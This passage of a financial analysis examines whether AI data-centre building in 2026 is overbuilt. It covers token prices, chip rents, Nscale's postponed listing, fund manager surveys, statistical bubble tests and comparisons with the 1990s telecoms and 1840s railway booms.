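The data for 2026 support part of this reply. EconoTimes reported in November that paid use of AI models had climbed 79% while average prices fell. With that much growth in use, total spending would have risen unless the average price had dropped by more than 44%. Silicon Data's index, which weights prices by actual use, fell from 79 cents per million tokens on 14 November to 65 cents a week later. The index also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so not all of the drop came from price cuts. It draws on services that pass requests to many models, and may miss large customers that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

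Phillips objects that investors need more dollars rather than more tokens, and that spending on AI has slowed sharply even as use has surged. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the fastest. Other companies may later do the same. But Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% between the second and third quarters.

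Phillips also concludes that providing AI costs more than customers pay for it, and that the gap is growing, because chip rents have risen while token prices have fallen. This doesn't follow from those two prices alone, because a developer's profit also depends on how many tokens it gets from each hour of chip time, which better software and smaller models can increase. The example below uses invented numbers and a rent of $3 per GPU-hour.

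| | Last year | This year, chips twice as productive | This year, chips four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 1,000m | 3,000m | 3,000m |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Customers' spending | $1,000 | $900 | $900 |
| Tokens per GPU-hour | 5m | 10m | 20m |
| GPU-hours needed | 200 | 300 | 150 |
| Chip rent | $600 | $900 | $450 |

In both versions of this year, use triples and spending falls by 10%. If the chips are twice as productive, the developer needs 50% more chip time than last year and spends all its revenue on rent. If they are four times as productive, it needs a quarter less chip time and makes a larger profit. Cheaper AI can therefore be good for developers and bad for neoclouds, or the other way round.

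Rents and A100 occupancy rose through most of 2026, so demand for chip time was evidently growing faster than efficiency gains could reduce it. Anthropic's computing costs grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter, which is consistent with this. Neoclouds benefited from these conditions, but they can't do so indefinitely, because developers pay the rent out of what their customers spend. If token prices keep falling faster than chips become more productive, developers will have to rent fewer chips, pay less for them, or cover the difference with investors' money.

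## Share prices in autumn 2026 and the delay of Nscale's listing

In autumn 2026, shares in many of the companies that supply AI chips were much cheaper than a year earlier, even though the chips cost more to rent. Nscale had hoped to list before the end of the year at a value of $30 billion or more. Investors suggested little more than half that, and by December Nscale had postponed the listing to 2027.

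### What investors paid and what Nscale hoped for

Investors have bought Nscale shares at two of its published valuations, $3.1 billion in September 2025 and $14.6 billion in March 2026. Even these are imperfect measures of its worth, because several of the buyers also sell equipment to data centres and gain from Nscale's growth in other ways.

The higher figures come from unnamed sources. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* gives a target of $35 billion. *消息称AI云厂商Nscale IPO估值目标遭投资者反对*, published by the Chinese news site TMTPost on 19 October 2026, puts the target at about $30 billion and reports that a group of investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion instead. Neither the targets nor the investors' range is a neutral estimate, because sellers benefit from starting negotiations at a high number and buyers from starting at a low one.

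The table compares each value with Nscale's annualised revenue in the same quarter and with its contract total. The March row uses the contract total from the end of 2025, and the autumn rows use the total from the end of August, $103.4 billion.

| | Value | Multiple of revenue | Value per dollar of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid, September 2025 | $3.1bn | 71 | not known |
| Price paid, March 2026 | $14.6bn | 99 | $0.38 |
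| Higher reported target, autumn 2026 | $35bn | 52 | $0.34 |
| Lower reported target, autumn 2026 | $30bn | 45 | $0.29 |
| Investors' suggestion, October 2026 | $16bn to $19bn | 24 to 28 | $0.15 to $0.18 |

Even $35 billion was a lower multiple of revenue than the March price, because Nscale's revenue had grown so quickly, and it was close to the March multiple of contract value. Nscale was in effect asking new shareholders to value its latest contracts almost as highly as its older ones. The investors' lower range is easy to defend, because most of the new contract value comes from Anthropic, and Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion to serve that contract. Their range is also about equal to one year of the illustrative $18.1 billion in revenue, while $35 billion is nearly two years of it.

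The convertible notes that Nscale sold in September don't settle the argument, because the buyers didn't have to decide what Nscale was worth. They will receive shares at a discount to the IPO price, whatever it is. *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Apollo, Citadel and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council among them. The $30 billion cap on the conversion price suggests only that the buyers thought a higher value was possible.

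People who bought shares in March could have lost money at the investors' range, even though it was above the March valuation. A company's value at listing normally includes the new shares it sells and any notes that convert. If Nscale sold $3 billion of new shares and its $3.36 billion of notes converted at a 15% discount, the notes would become shares worth about $3.95 billion. New shareholders and noteholders would then own roughly $7 billion of the company.

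| Value at listing | Left for existing shareholders | Compared with March |
|---|---|---|
| $35bn | $28.0bn | 92% more |
| $30bn | $23.0bn | 58% more |
| $19bn | $12.0bn | 17% less |
| $16bn | $9.0bn | 38% less |

On these assumptions, Nscale would have to list at a valuation of about $21.5 billion for the March investors to break even, or more if it has issued other shares since. If the suggested range left out both the notes and the new shares, those investors would have gained 10% to 30%. Otherwise they had a strong reason to wait for a better price.

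### The fall in AI shares

CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40% in October. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315 on 5 November. That left the index about 12% below its October record.

Chip stocks did worse. The PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*. That was only 0.5% below its level on 5 November, so the wider market had stayed low for a month without falling much further.

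The Reuters article *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* linked the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

The worry about returns is the only one that directly concerns overbuilding. Expensive finance can hurt a neocloud even if its data centres are full. Slower construction would make overbuilding less likely, and companies with working data centres might be able to charge more. But it would hurt chip makers, which depend on new building, and Nscale, which was operating only about 5% of its contracted capacity.

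Neocloud shares also moved sharply on company news. CoreWeave's shares rose nearly 25% on 11 November after it reported its results, according to 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026). They fell about 7% the next day, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. Nebius's shares fell about 17% that same day after it gave a weak forecast. Changes in customers' need for computing power over two days can't fully explain moves this large.

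### How the listing slipped

In August Bloomberg reported that Nscale could list as early as September and raise up to $3 billion. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* said an offering of that size might suit investors, who had been eager to buy shares in the rocket and AI company SpaceX at its IPO. It also warned that Nscale might have to cut its offering, as CoreWeave had.

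Nscale filed its S-1 in September. On 18 October The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent capacity at Loughton in Essex. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that grid officials had told Nscale the site wouldn't have enough power until the 2030s. Nscale said that its relationship with Microsoft was still "strong and long-term" and that it was looking for other sources of power.

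The dispute over Nscale's value became public a day later. TMTPost reports that Nscale had not yet started presenting the offering to investors and was still answering the SEC's comments on its filing. It therefore could not have listed immediately even if everyone had agreed on a price.

On 10 November The Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were considering pausing the listing until 2027. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Two days later Nscale amended its S-1, which kept an earlier listing possible. Nscale had previously said that its resources would last at least 12 months, but according to 东方财富网, it said in the amendment that it would need more funding in 2027.

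A press report on 3 December, based on unnamed sources, gave the first quarter of 2027 as the new target for the listing. March was the most likely month, although the date could still change, possibly to an earlier one. The chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, had slowed hiring until the IPO was complete.

If Nscale lists in March, US rules on how old a company's accounts can be will normally require it to publish audited figures for the whole of 2026. Those figures will be more reliable than the unaudited nine-month estimates.

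### Weak markets, late buildings or doubts about Nscale

东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to both shaken investor confidence and construction problems in Britain and Norway.

The market's fall can explain most of the gap in price. The investors' range was 37% to 47% below $30 billion, similar to the fall in CoreWeave's shares in October, so they could have reached it by marking down all neoclouds, without any particular concern about Nscale. But the Nasdaq's worst day can't have started the dispute, because investors had suggested the lower range more than two weeks earlier.

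Loughton was too small to justify such a large cut by itself. Nscale had planned to install 23,040 GPUs there, using 50 megawatts at first, which is about 5% of the GPUs and 4% of the power in its contracts. Wheatley also mentions leaks in the cooling system, regulatory problems and a fire at a site in Norway. These delays matter more as a sign of whether Nscale can open the Monarch campus on time. Anthropic can terminate its contract there if Nscale opens late or doesn't find the money.

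Another concern is Microsoft, which has decided not to renew a contract with Nscale in Texas, according to 金融界. If this is the Ward County contract, Nscale will probably not lose the income for years, because Microsoft's contracts run until 2033. But Nscale would need another tenant after that to help cover the last three years of its lease from Ionic. Nscale expects Microsoft to remain an important customer.

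Investors have a more specific reason to doubt Nscale because its IPO would cover only a small part of Monarch's remaining cost. Anyone buying shares would have to expect the company to borrow much more, sell more shares, or both.

The Information reported that deals at Nscale and Firmus also depended on Nvidia's willingness to keep investing, according to Dina, and that venture investors expected Nvidia to slow down after Huang left. Huang returned on 23 November, NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. News of Nscale's delay came ten days later, so his absence was probably not the main cause.

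The weak market best explains the low price investors suggested. Nscale was badly exposed to the market because it had so much left to build. A neocloud with finished sites and paying tenants could have postponed its IPO without putting its largest contract at risk.

### Why Anthropic could still list

Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share and raised more than it had planned, so investors were still buying AI shares. Its shares were much easier to sell than Nscale's because its third-quarter revenue was about 100 times larger and it already had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments. Nscale needs outside money to deliver what it has already sold to customers.

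The two companies also face different risks from overbuilding. If there were too many data centres, rents would fall. Nscale would earn less on any capacity it had to rent out again, while Anthropic could buy extra computing power more cheaply. An investor who expected a glut could therefore reasonably buy Anthropic's shares and avoid Nscale's. Anthropic is only partly protected, because it has already committed to spending $900.9 billion, much of it under minimum-payment contracts that it can't easily leave.

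Anthropic's success is weak evidence against overbuilding. But it does show that an attractive enough company could still raise a lot of money, so the poor market alone can't explain why Nscale failed to list.

### Firmus and other companies raising money

Firmus, the Australian data-centre operator, had still not listed by mid-October. According to Capital Brief's *Firmus float falters as AI-driven IPO boom envelops Wall Street*, investors had expected it to list in Australia in June, and then in September. Sources close to the company said it had never confirmed a date. The autumn fall in share prices cannot explain the first delays, which came while large AI companies were preparing their own IPOs in a strong American market.

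Investors cited Firmus's failed IPO when they argued for a lower price for Nscale. A failed IPO can make investors more cautious about the next company even if its customers and sites are completely different, so the two troubled listings are not independent evidence that demand for computing is weak.

Nvidia has supported other companies that planned to list. In September it bought shares in SB Energy, a developer of power projects and data centres, at 90% of their IPO price, Stanciuc reports. By then Nvidia held about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips. Its purchases, like those at CoreWeave's IPO, are weak evidence of what independent investors would pay.

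Cerebras had a very successful IPO in May, when investors were more optimistic. It also differs from Nscale in designing its own chips. Nscale's difficulties are better evidence about the market for neoclouds with large unfinished sites than about the market for computing suppliers as a whole.

### Can share prices reveal overbuilding?

If a neocloud has a lot of debt, a rise in interest rates can cause a large fall in its share price even when demand hasn't changed. Suppose a data centre earns $15 million a year for ten years after running costs, and its owner owes lenders $70 million. If investors want a return of 8% a year, the data centre is worth about $101 million and the shares about $31 million. If they want 10% and earnings stay the same, the data centre is worth about $92 million and the shares about $22 million, a 28% fall in the value of the shares.

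Falling share prices can still be a sign of weaker future demand. Investors may notice before a neocloud does that its customers will struggle to pay or renew their contracts. But share prices also reflect interest rates, politics and the company's own problems, and outsiders can't easily separate these effects.

Nscale's postponement mainly reflects a disagreement about price. Customers were still ordering capacity at the time. In late September, Anthropic exercised a contractual right to buy more in West Virginia, according to 金融界. Microsoft left the unfinished Loughton site because it had no prospect of adequate power for years, not because Microsoft no longer needed the capacity.

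The delay may reduce the risk of overbuilding. If Nscale can't raise enough money for Monarch, it will open fewer data centres, and other neoclouds will face less competition for tenants.

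## What analysts and past investment booms say about a bubble

Professional investors turned against AI spending in the same weeks that Nscale's listing was delayed. Their opinions matter to Nscale because they decide which companies get money. Those opinions are weaker evidence about whether companies are overbuilding, since few fund managers have read the customer contracts or know how heavily customers use their chips.

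### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America's monthly fund manager survey for November 2026 ran from the 6th to the 12th and covered 169 investors who manage $461 billion. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that a record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and that 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026) gives the 38% as a net figure, meaning the share who saw too much investment minus the share who saw too little. According to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020.

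The bank also asks managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. A manager can name an AI bubble without believing that one exists. The June figures below come from 卜's *高处不胜寒？*, and the October figures come from JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026) and Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026).

| 2026 survey | Net share holding more technology shares than usual | Share naming an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk |
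|---|---|---|
| June | 26% | 28% |
| October | 37% | 23% |
| November | 12% | 34% |

Of these three months, managers worried least about a bubble in October, when they held the most technology shares. Chip shares then fell 27% between early October and mid-November, according to Al Bayan. The managers mostly became cautious after prices had dropped, so the survey reflects their mood better than it predicts prices.

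In October's survey of 161 investors, about 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to JRJ. The respondents were still buying at the time.

### Analysts and their interests

In November, Morgan Stanley thought AI spending could make 2027 a good year for taking risks, and Goldman Sachs expected the main American share index to rise 17% in 12 months, according to Al Bayan. Both banks are working on Nscale's IPO and would earn fees from it, which is a reason to discount their optimism. Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's strategist, said investors wanted companies to pause AI spending, and advised caution. He based his argument on investors' mood and holdings, not on customers' demand for data centres.

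According to *The $650B Zero-ROI Disconnect*, Goldman's Ben Snider estimated that the largest technology companies would need more than $1 trillion in annual profits to maintain their usual returns, over twice the $450 billion that analysts expected for 2026. Goldman gains from more AI offerings, which makes a warning from one of its analysts more credible.

Some critics think the boom will fail outright. Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that adding ever more data and chips cannot produce superintelligence, so the data-centre bubble must pop. But data centres can pay for themselves without superintelligence if they have enough customers, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Marcus objects more simply in *data center madness* that AI revenue is in the tens or low hundreds of billions of dollars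 while the investment is in the trillions. He is a long-standing critic of the AI industry, but comparing revenue with investment is a reasonable starting point.

Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, makes the most detailed case against neoclouds in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). The paper compares the cost of moving data between a chip and its memory, a step that limits how fast most models can write. A company that buys new chips in 2026 pays about 17 cents per petabyte, including the purchase price, while a company with older chips that are already paid off pays about 5 cents. The company with older chips can therefore make a profit at prices that would cause its competitor to lose money.

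The gap narrows to about 1.9 times for chips bought in 2027, then widens to between three and four times by 2030 as more old chips are paid off. Nscale plans to open Monarch with new chips in late 2027, so it may be buying at the best time. In Matsuoka's analysis, chips delivered in 2028 and 2029 are the most exposed, so a delay would be more expensive.

Anthropic's six-year contract protects Nscale from this competition at first. Old chips also have too little memory to run the largest models cheaply. One such model needs about ten H100s but only three of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The argument therefore applies most strongly to neoclouds that rent out chips by the hour, and it will matter more to Nscale when its contracts end.

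### How much revenue would repay the investment?

Estimates of the revenue that AI needs range from $650 billion to $2 trillion a year. They differ partly because they cover different amounts of building, and partly because of two assumptions: how long the assets last and how much of the revenue goes on running costs. The annual revenue needed is

investment × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ (1 − c),

where r is the yearly return, n is the number of years the assets earn money, and c is the share of revenue spent on running costs. The table applies this to $1 trillion of investment with a 10% return.

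| Years of earnings | Running costs 25% of revenue | Running costs 40% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $421bn a year | $526bn a year |
| 6 | $306bn a year | $383bn a year |
| 10 | $217bn a year | $271bn a year |

Nscale's illustration of its future earnings implies running costs of about 25%, while CoreWeave's recent results are closer to 40%. Analysts who agree on the cost of the building boom could still differ by more than a factor of two on the revenue it needs.

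J.P. Morgan estimates that AI investment needs $650 billion of new annual revenue to earn a 10% return, according to anomalyinvestments in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*. That piece puts actual AI revenue at $50 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, so estimates of the gap go out of date quickly. The consultancy Bain estimates that AI could bring in $1.2 trillion a year by 2030 after strong growth, but that the spending requires $2 trillion, according to Dubach in *AI Capex Arms Race*.

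Goldman Sachs has modelled how much companies will build. Its assumptions imply a cost of about $40 million per megawatt for chips, buildings and power, roughly a quarter less than the planning estimate for Monarch. The model starts from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so it can show how many data centres those chips would need but not whether anyone will pay to use them.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines what companies must expect if their spending is sensible. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and planned to roughly double it in 2026. Depending on the scenario, spending on this path implies anywhere from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra economic growth by 2030. The method assumes that the companies have judged their investment correctly, so it can't show whether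 they are overbuilding.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by three Bank of Italy economists, is much more optimistic. It estimates that new data centres could soon produce services worth about as much as the investment in them. The estimate uses the high utilisation and rental prices of the time, so it describes a shortage well but is a poor guide to a six-year investment. Large customers also pay much less than those prices. Anthropic's rent at Monarch, for example, would be only 25 to 31 cents a year for each dollar of cost.

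AI developers also have to recover the cost of their models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates, from how quickly customers move to newer models, that a leading model must reach annualised revenue of $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to recover its training cost. Anthropic's revenue is far above that, but the result still matters to neoclouds because a developer that falls behind for a few months could lose much of the income it uses to pay them.

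### Does demand have to double every year?

Matsuoka also estimates how fast use must grow to fill the planned data centres. Announced plans would raise capacity about 2.6 times by 2029. But each token needs about 30% less data movement every year, so the number of tokens must grow much faster than capacity. If the number of tokens doubles every year, data movement grows by a factor of 1.4 a year (2 × 0.7) and reaches about 2.7 times its starting level after three years, just enough to fill the new capacity.

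| Yearly growth in tokens | Data movement after three years | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 45% |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 90% |
| 2.5 times | 5.4 times | Demand is twice the capacity |

A fairly small change in growth therefore separates a glut from a severe shortage. Tokens have to grow 1.6-fold to reach 90% if efficiency improves by 15% a year, and 2.4-fold if it improves by 45%.

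Reported AI use was growing four- to sevenfold a year in mid-2026, but Matsuoka thinks the underlying rate was two- to threefold. Google's total, for example, includes AI summaries that people didn't ask for. Agents also reread the same text many times, and companies have begun to cut this waste.

Matsuoka puts the chance of a crash at 25% and the chance that demand absorbs all the supply at 20%. These odds are judgements, and the crash figure moved between 15% and 30% as the analysis developed. The calculation also assumes fixed building plans, but companies would cancel some projects if use slowed, and Nscale's trouble raising money shows how investors can force them to.

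### Statistical tests for a bubble

Economists can also look for a bubble in share prices. Suppose a share costs $10 more than its future earnings justify, and buyers want a return of 10% a year. They will pay the extra $10 only if they expect that extra amount to grow to $11 next year and $12.10 the year after. A bubble should therefore make prices grow explosively until it bursts.

But a useful new technology can do the same. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with no bubble, in which a technology temporarily raised profits. The standard test for bubbles should have given a false alarm in 5% of cases, but it gave one in 93% to 100%.

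They then estimated what the Nasdaq index should be worth from productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and tested whether the unexplained part of the price grew explosively. They found that it did from December 1999 to March 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, but not from 2020 to 2025.

This is useful evidence against a bubble in the whole index, but it doesn't address overbuilding. In their model, 10% more investment in information technology raises the justified price by about 23%, so even spending on a wasteful data centre would make shares look better value. The result still holds when they leave that investment out, but their data stop in December 2025, before most of the events that worry investors now.

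Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adjusted the test for periods when prices swing more than usual. They also found no bubble in the Nasdaq, but they did find signs of one in six of 12 large technology companies after 2022. Alphabet, TSMC and the memory maker Micron still showed these signs at the end of the data. The threshold allows about a 10% chance of a false alarm for each company, so one or two of the six could be mistakes.

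The test uses only share prices, which is a serious weakness in Micron's case. Memory contract prices rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka, so investors had good reason to pay much more for a memory maker's shares. Neither set of tests includes a neocloud, and CoreWeave has been listed for too short a time for a reliable result.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, suggest judging each part of the industry separately. They see "localized bubble dynamics" in areas such as speculative data-centre projects and highly valued private AI developers, but solid earnings at the largest suppliers. They propose tests but do not run them, so their view is an informed reading of other people's evidence. That view fits the companies examined here, since Nscale and Nvidia depend on the same boom but have very different profits.

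### The best case for lasting demand

Supporters of the building boom can combine the evidence into an argument with four premises.

1. **Customers outside the AI industry pay for AI and keep buying more.** Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Critics reply that many can leave with little notice. They can, but they would have to cut their spending by almost 90% to return to the previous year's level.
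2. **Customers rent nearly all the available chips.** Even the six-year-old A100 was 90% occupied in September. Tenants may leave some rented chips idle, but if many did, they would try to pass them on and rents would fall. Instead, rents rose for most of 2026. The brokers' reports in late November could be an early sign of a change.
3. **Builders usually find a customer first, and the largest customers can pay.** Microsoft and Anthropic account for most of Nscale's contracts. Anthropic could leave if Nscale is late, but it would probably rent elsewhere, so this is mainly a risk to Nscale rather than to demand.
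4. **Use will keep growing faster than efficiency.** It did so in 2026. Matsuoka objects that efficiency gains are permanent while rapid growth is not. Supporters can cite the Jevons paradox, but it doesn't establish that use will double every year until 2029.

If all four are true, customers will fill the new data centres at prices that cover their cost. There is good evidence for the first three but little for the last.

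### The best case for overbuilding

The opposing argument doesn't require AI to be useless or customers to disappear.

1. **Planned capacity needs several times today's AI revenue.** Nvidia's sales and the required-revenue estimates both support this. Supporters answer that revenue is growing fast, and Anthropic could cover its bills with growth of about 35% a year. But that would pay for one developer's commitments, not for every data centre under construction.
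2. **A few developers have promised much of the money.** Anthropic and OpenAI have stated commitments of about $2.3 trillion between them. Anthropic could keep paying for years without growth, which protects its landlords, but it would stop ordering more, and builders without tenants would suffer first.
3. **Much of the capacity will open at about the same time.** Ornn's estimates imply that the B200's rent will fall by almost half after the first year. Delays in getting power and finance will spread out some openings. They will also push projects into 2028 and 2029, when more competing capacity should be ready.
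4. **Owners can't wait long for demand to catch up.** Chips age and loans fall due. The A100's long life is a good reply, but it depended partly on the shortage of newer chips, and H100 rents fell sharply the last time supply caught up.

If these premises hold, some owners will fail to recover their costs even while AI use grows. Supporters and critics could both be right, because most of the evidence for strong demand concerns 2026 and 2027, while most of the evidence for overbuilding concerns later years.

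### The telecoms boom of the late 1990s

American telecoms companies also built for a technology that people wanted. Congress opened the market to more competition in 1996, and internet use was growing quickly. Over about five years, companies spent roughly half a trillion dollars, much of it borrowed, on cables, switches and wireless networks. They laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre, counting each strand in a cable separately.

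Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold. Even sixteenfold growth was a disaster for companies that had borrowed to serve the faster growth. Investors could make the same mistake with counts of AI tokens if much of the growth is repeated or unrequested text.

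Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of fibre in use below 5%. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench costs far more than adding spare strands to the cable. But better equipment let each strand carry much more traffic, so capacity grew even where companies laid no new cable. Prices collapsed, and companies couldn't repay their debts.

Equipment makers had lent to their customers, as Nvidia does now. Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer finance by 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. One borrower, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001, and another company bought most of its business for about $42 million. Lucent lost around $16 billion that year. Nvidia's guarantees, commitments and investments in neoclouds total more than $170 billion, or about 37% of its annualised sales, which is a larger share than Lucent's. But Nvidia is far more profitable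 than Lucent was.

Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, then the largest American bankruptcy. WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud, so overbuilding doesn't fully explain its collapse.

Traffic kept growing through the crash, and video services later needed far more bandwidth. Dubach points out that the overbuilt fibre network eventually ran at capacity. By then, many of the original investors had lost their money.

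### How AI data centres differ from fibre

AI companies are short of capacity now, which is the clearest difference from the telecoms boom. Telecoms companies kept laying fibre while they had unused fibre, whereas Nscale has tenants waiting for buildings. Many telecoms builders expected customers to come later, and some swapped capacity with each other and counted the swaps as revenue. Nscale usually signs a contract before it builds.

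Microsoft, with its profits, and Anthropic, with its cash, are also stronger customers than many of the start-ups that rented telecoms networks. OpenAI, which made heavy losses in 2025, looks more like a customer from the telecoms boom.

AI compares much less favourably on how long its assets last. Fibre can work for decades, but an AI chip may earn most of its money in a few years. In this invented example, each asset costs $100 million and customers arrive five years late. The values are the worth of future earnings at the start, if investors want a 10% return.

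| | Fibre | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings after running costs | $15m a year for 20 years | $25m a year for 6 years |
| Value if customers arrive at once | $128m | $109m |
| Value if customers arrive five years late | $71m | $14m |

Because the customers came late, the fibre owner lost a little under half of the value and the chip owner lost almost all of it. AI builders therefore have to be right about when demand will arrive as well as how much there will be.

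Land, buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. They make up about a third of Monarch's planned cost, and another company could use them after a long slump, though it might have to replace the cooling or wiring for newer chips. Nscale's power plant could be the most valuable remaining part because electricity is hard to get.

### The railway booms

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s also produced useful construction and poor returns. Sarkar and Wells describe a sharp boom followed by a severe reversal, because investors had expected more than the railways could earn. Parliament approved about 4,500 miles of new line in 1846 alone, but around a third of the lines approved during the boom were never built. Railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850.

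Investors often paid only a small deposit for a railway share, and the company could demand the rest as construction went on. Many of these demands came after share prices had fallen, but shareholders were legally required to pay. This helped railways finish lines that new investors would have refused to fund. Nscale can draw on loans it has already signed, but nobody has to provide the further $30 billion that Monarch needs. A loss of confidence could therefore stop AI construction earlier, which would leave less spare capacity and more unfinished sites.

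### Why useful infrastructure can ruin its first investors

Wang and Chen cite the economic historian Carlota Perez, who argues that new technologies often go through an early period of excited investment before the wider economy learns to use them well. They also cite Paul David's work on electricity, which shows that gains can come late because businesses have to reorganise first. Early investors may be right about the technology but unable to wait for the gains.

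Suppose a company builds a network for $100 million, borrowing $70 million at 8% interest and raising $30 million from shareholders. It expects to earn $15 million a year after running costs, but competitors have built too much, prices fall and it earns only $5 million. That doesn't cover the $5.6 million in annual interest, so the company goes bankrupt and a new owner buys the network for $40 million. The shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $30 million, but the new owner earns the same $5 million a year from the same customers, a 12.5% return.

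The new owner can also charge less, because it paid only $40 million. Customers benefit, and the lower price may encourage new uses. A competitor that still owes the full cost of its own network has to match those prices, and may go bankrupt too. Something similar happened with Global Crossing's network. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. In 2011 Level 3, another network company, agreed to buy the business for about $3 billion, including debt.
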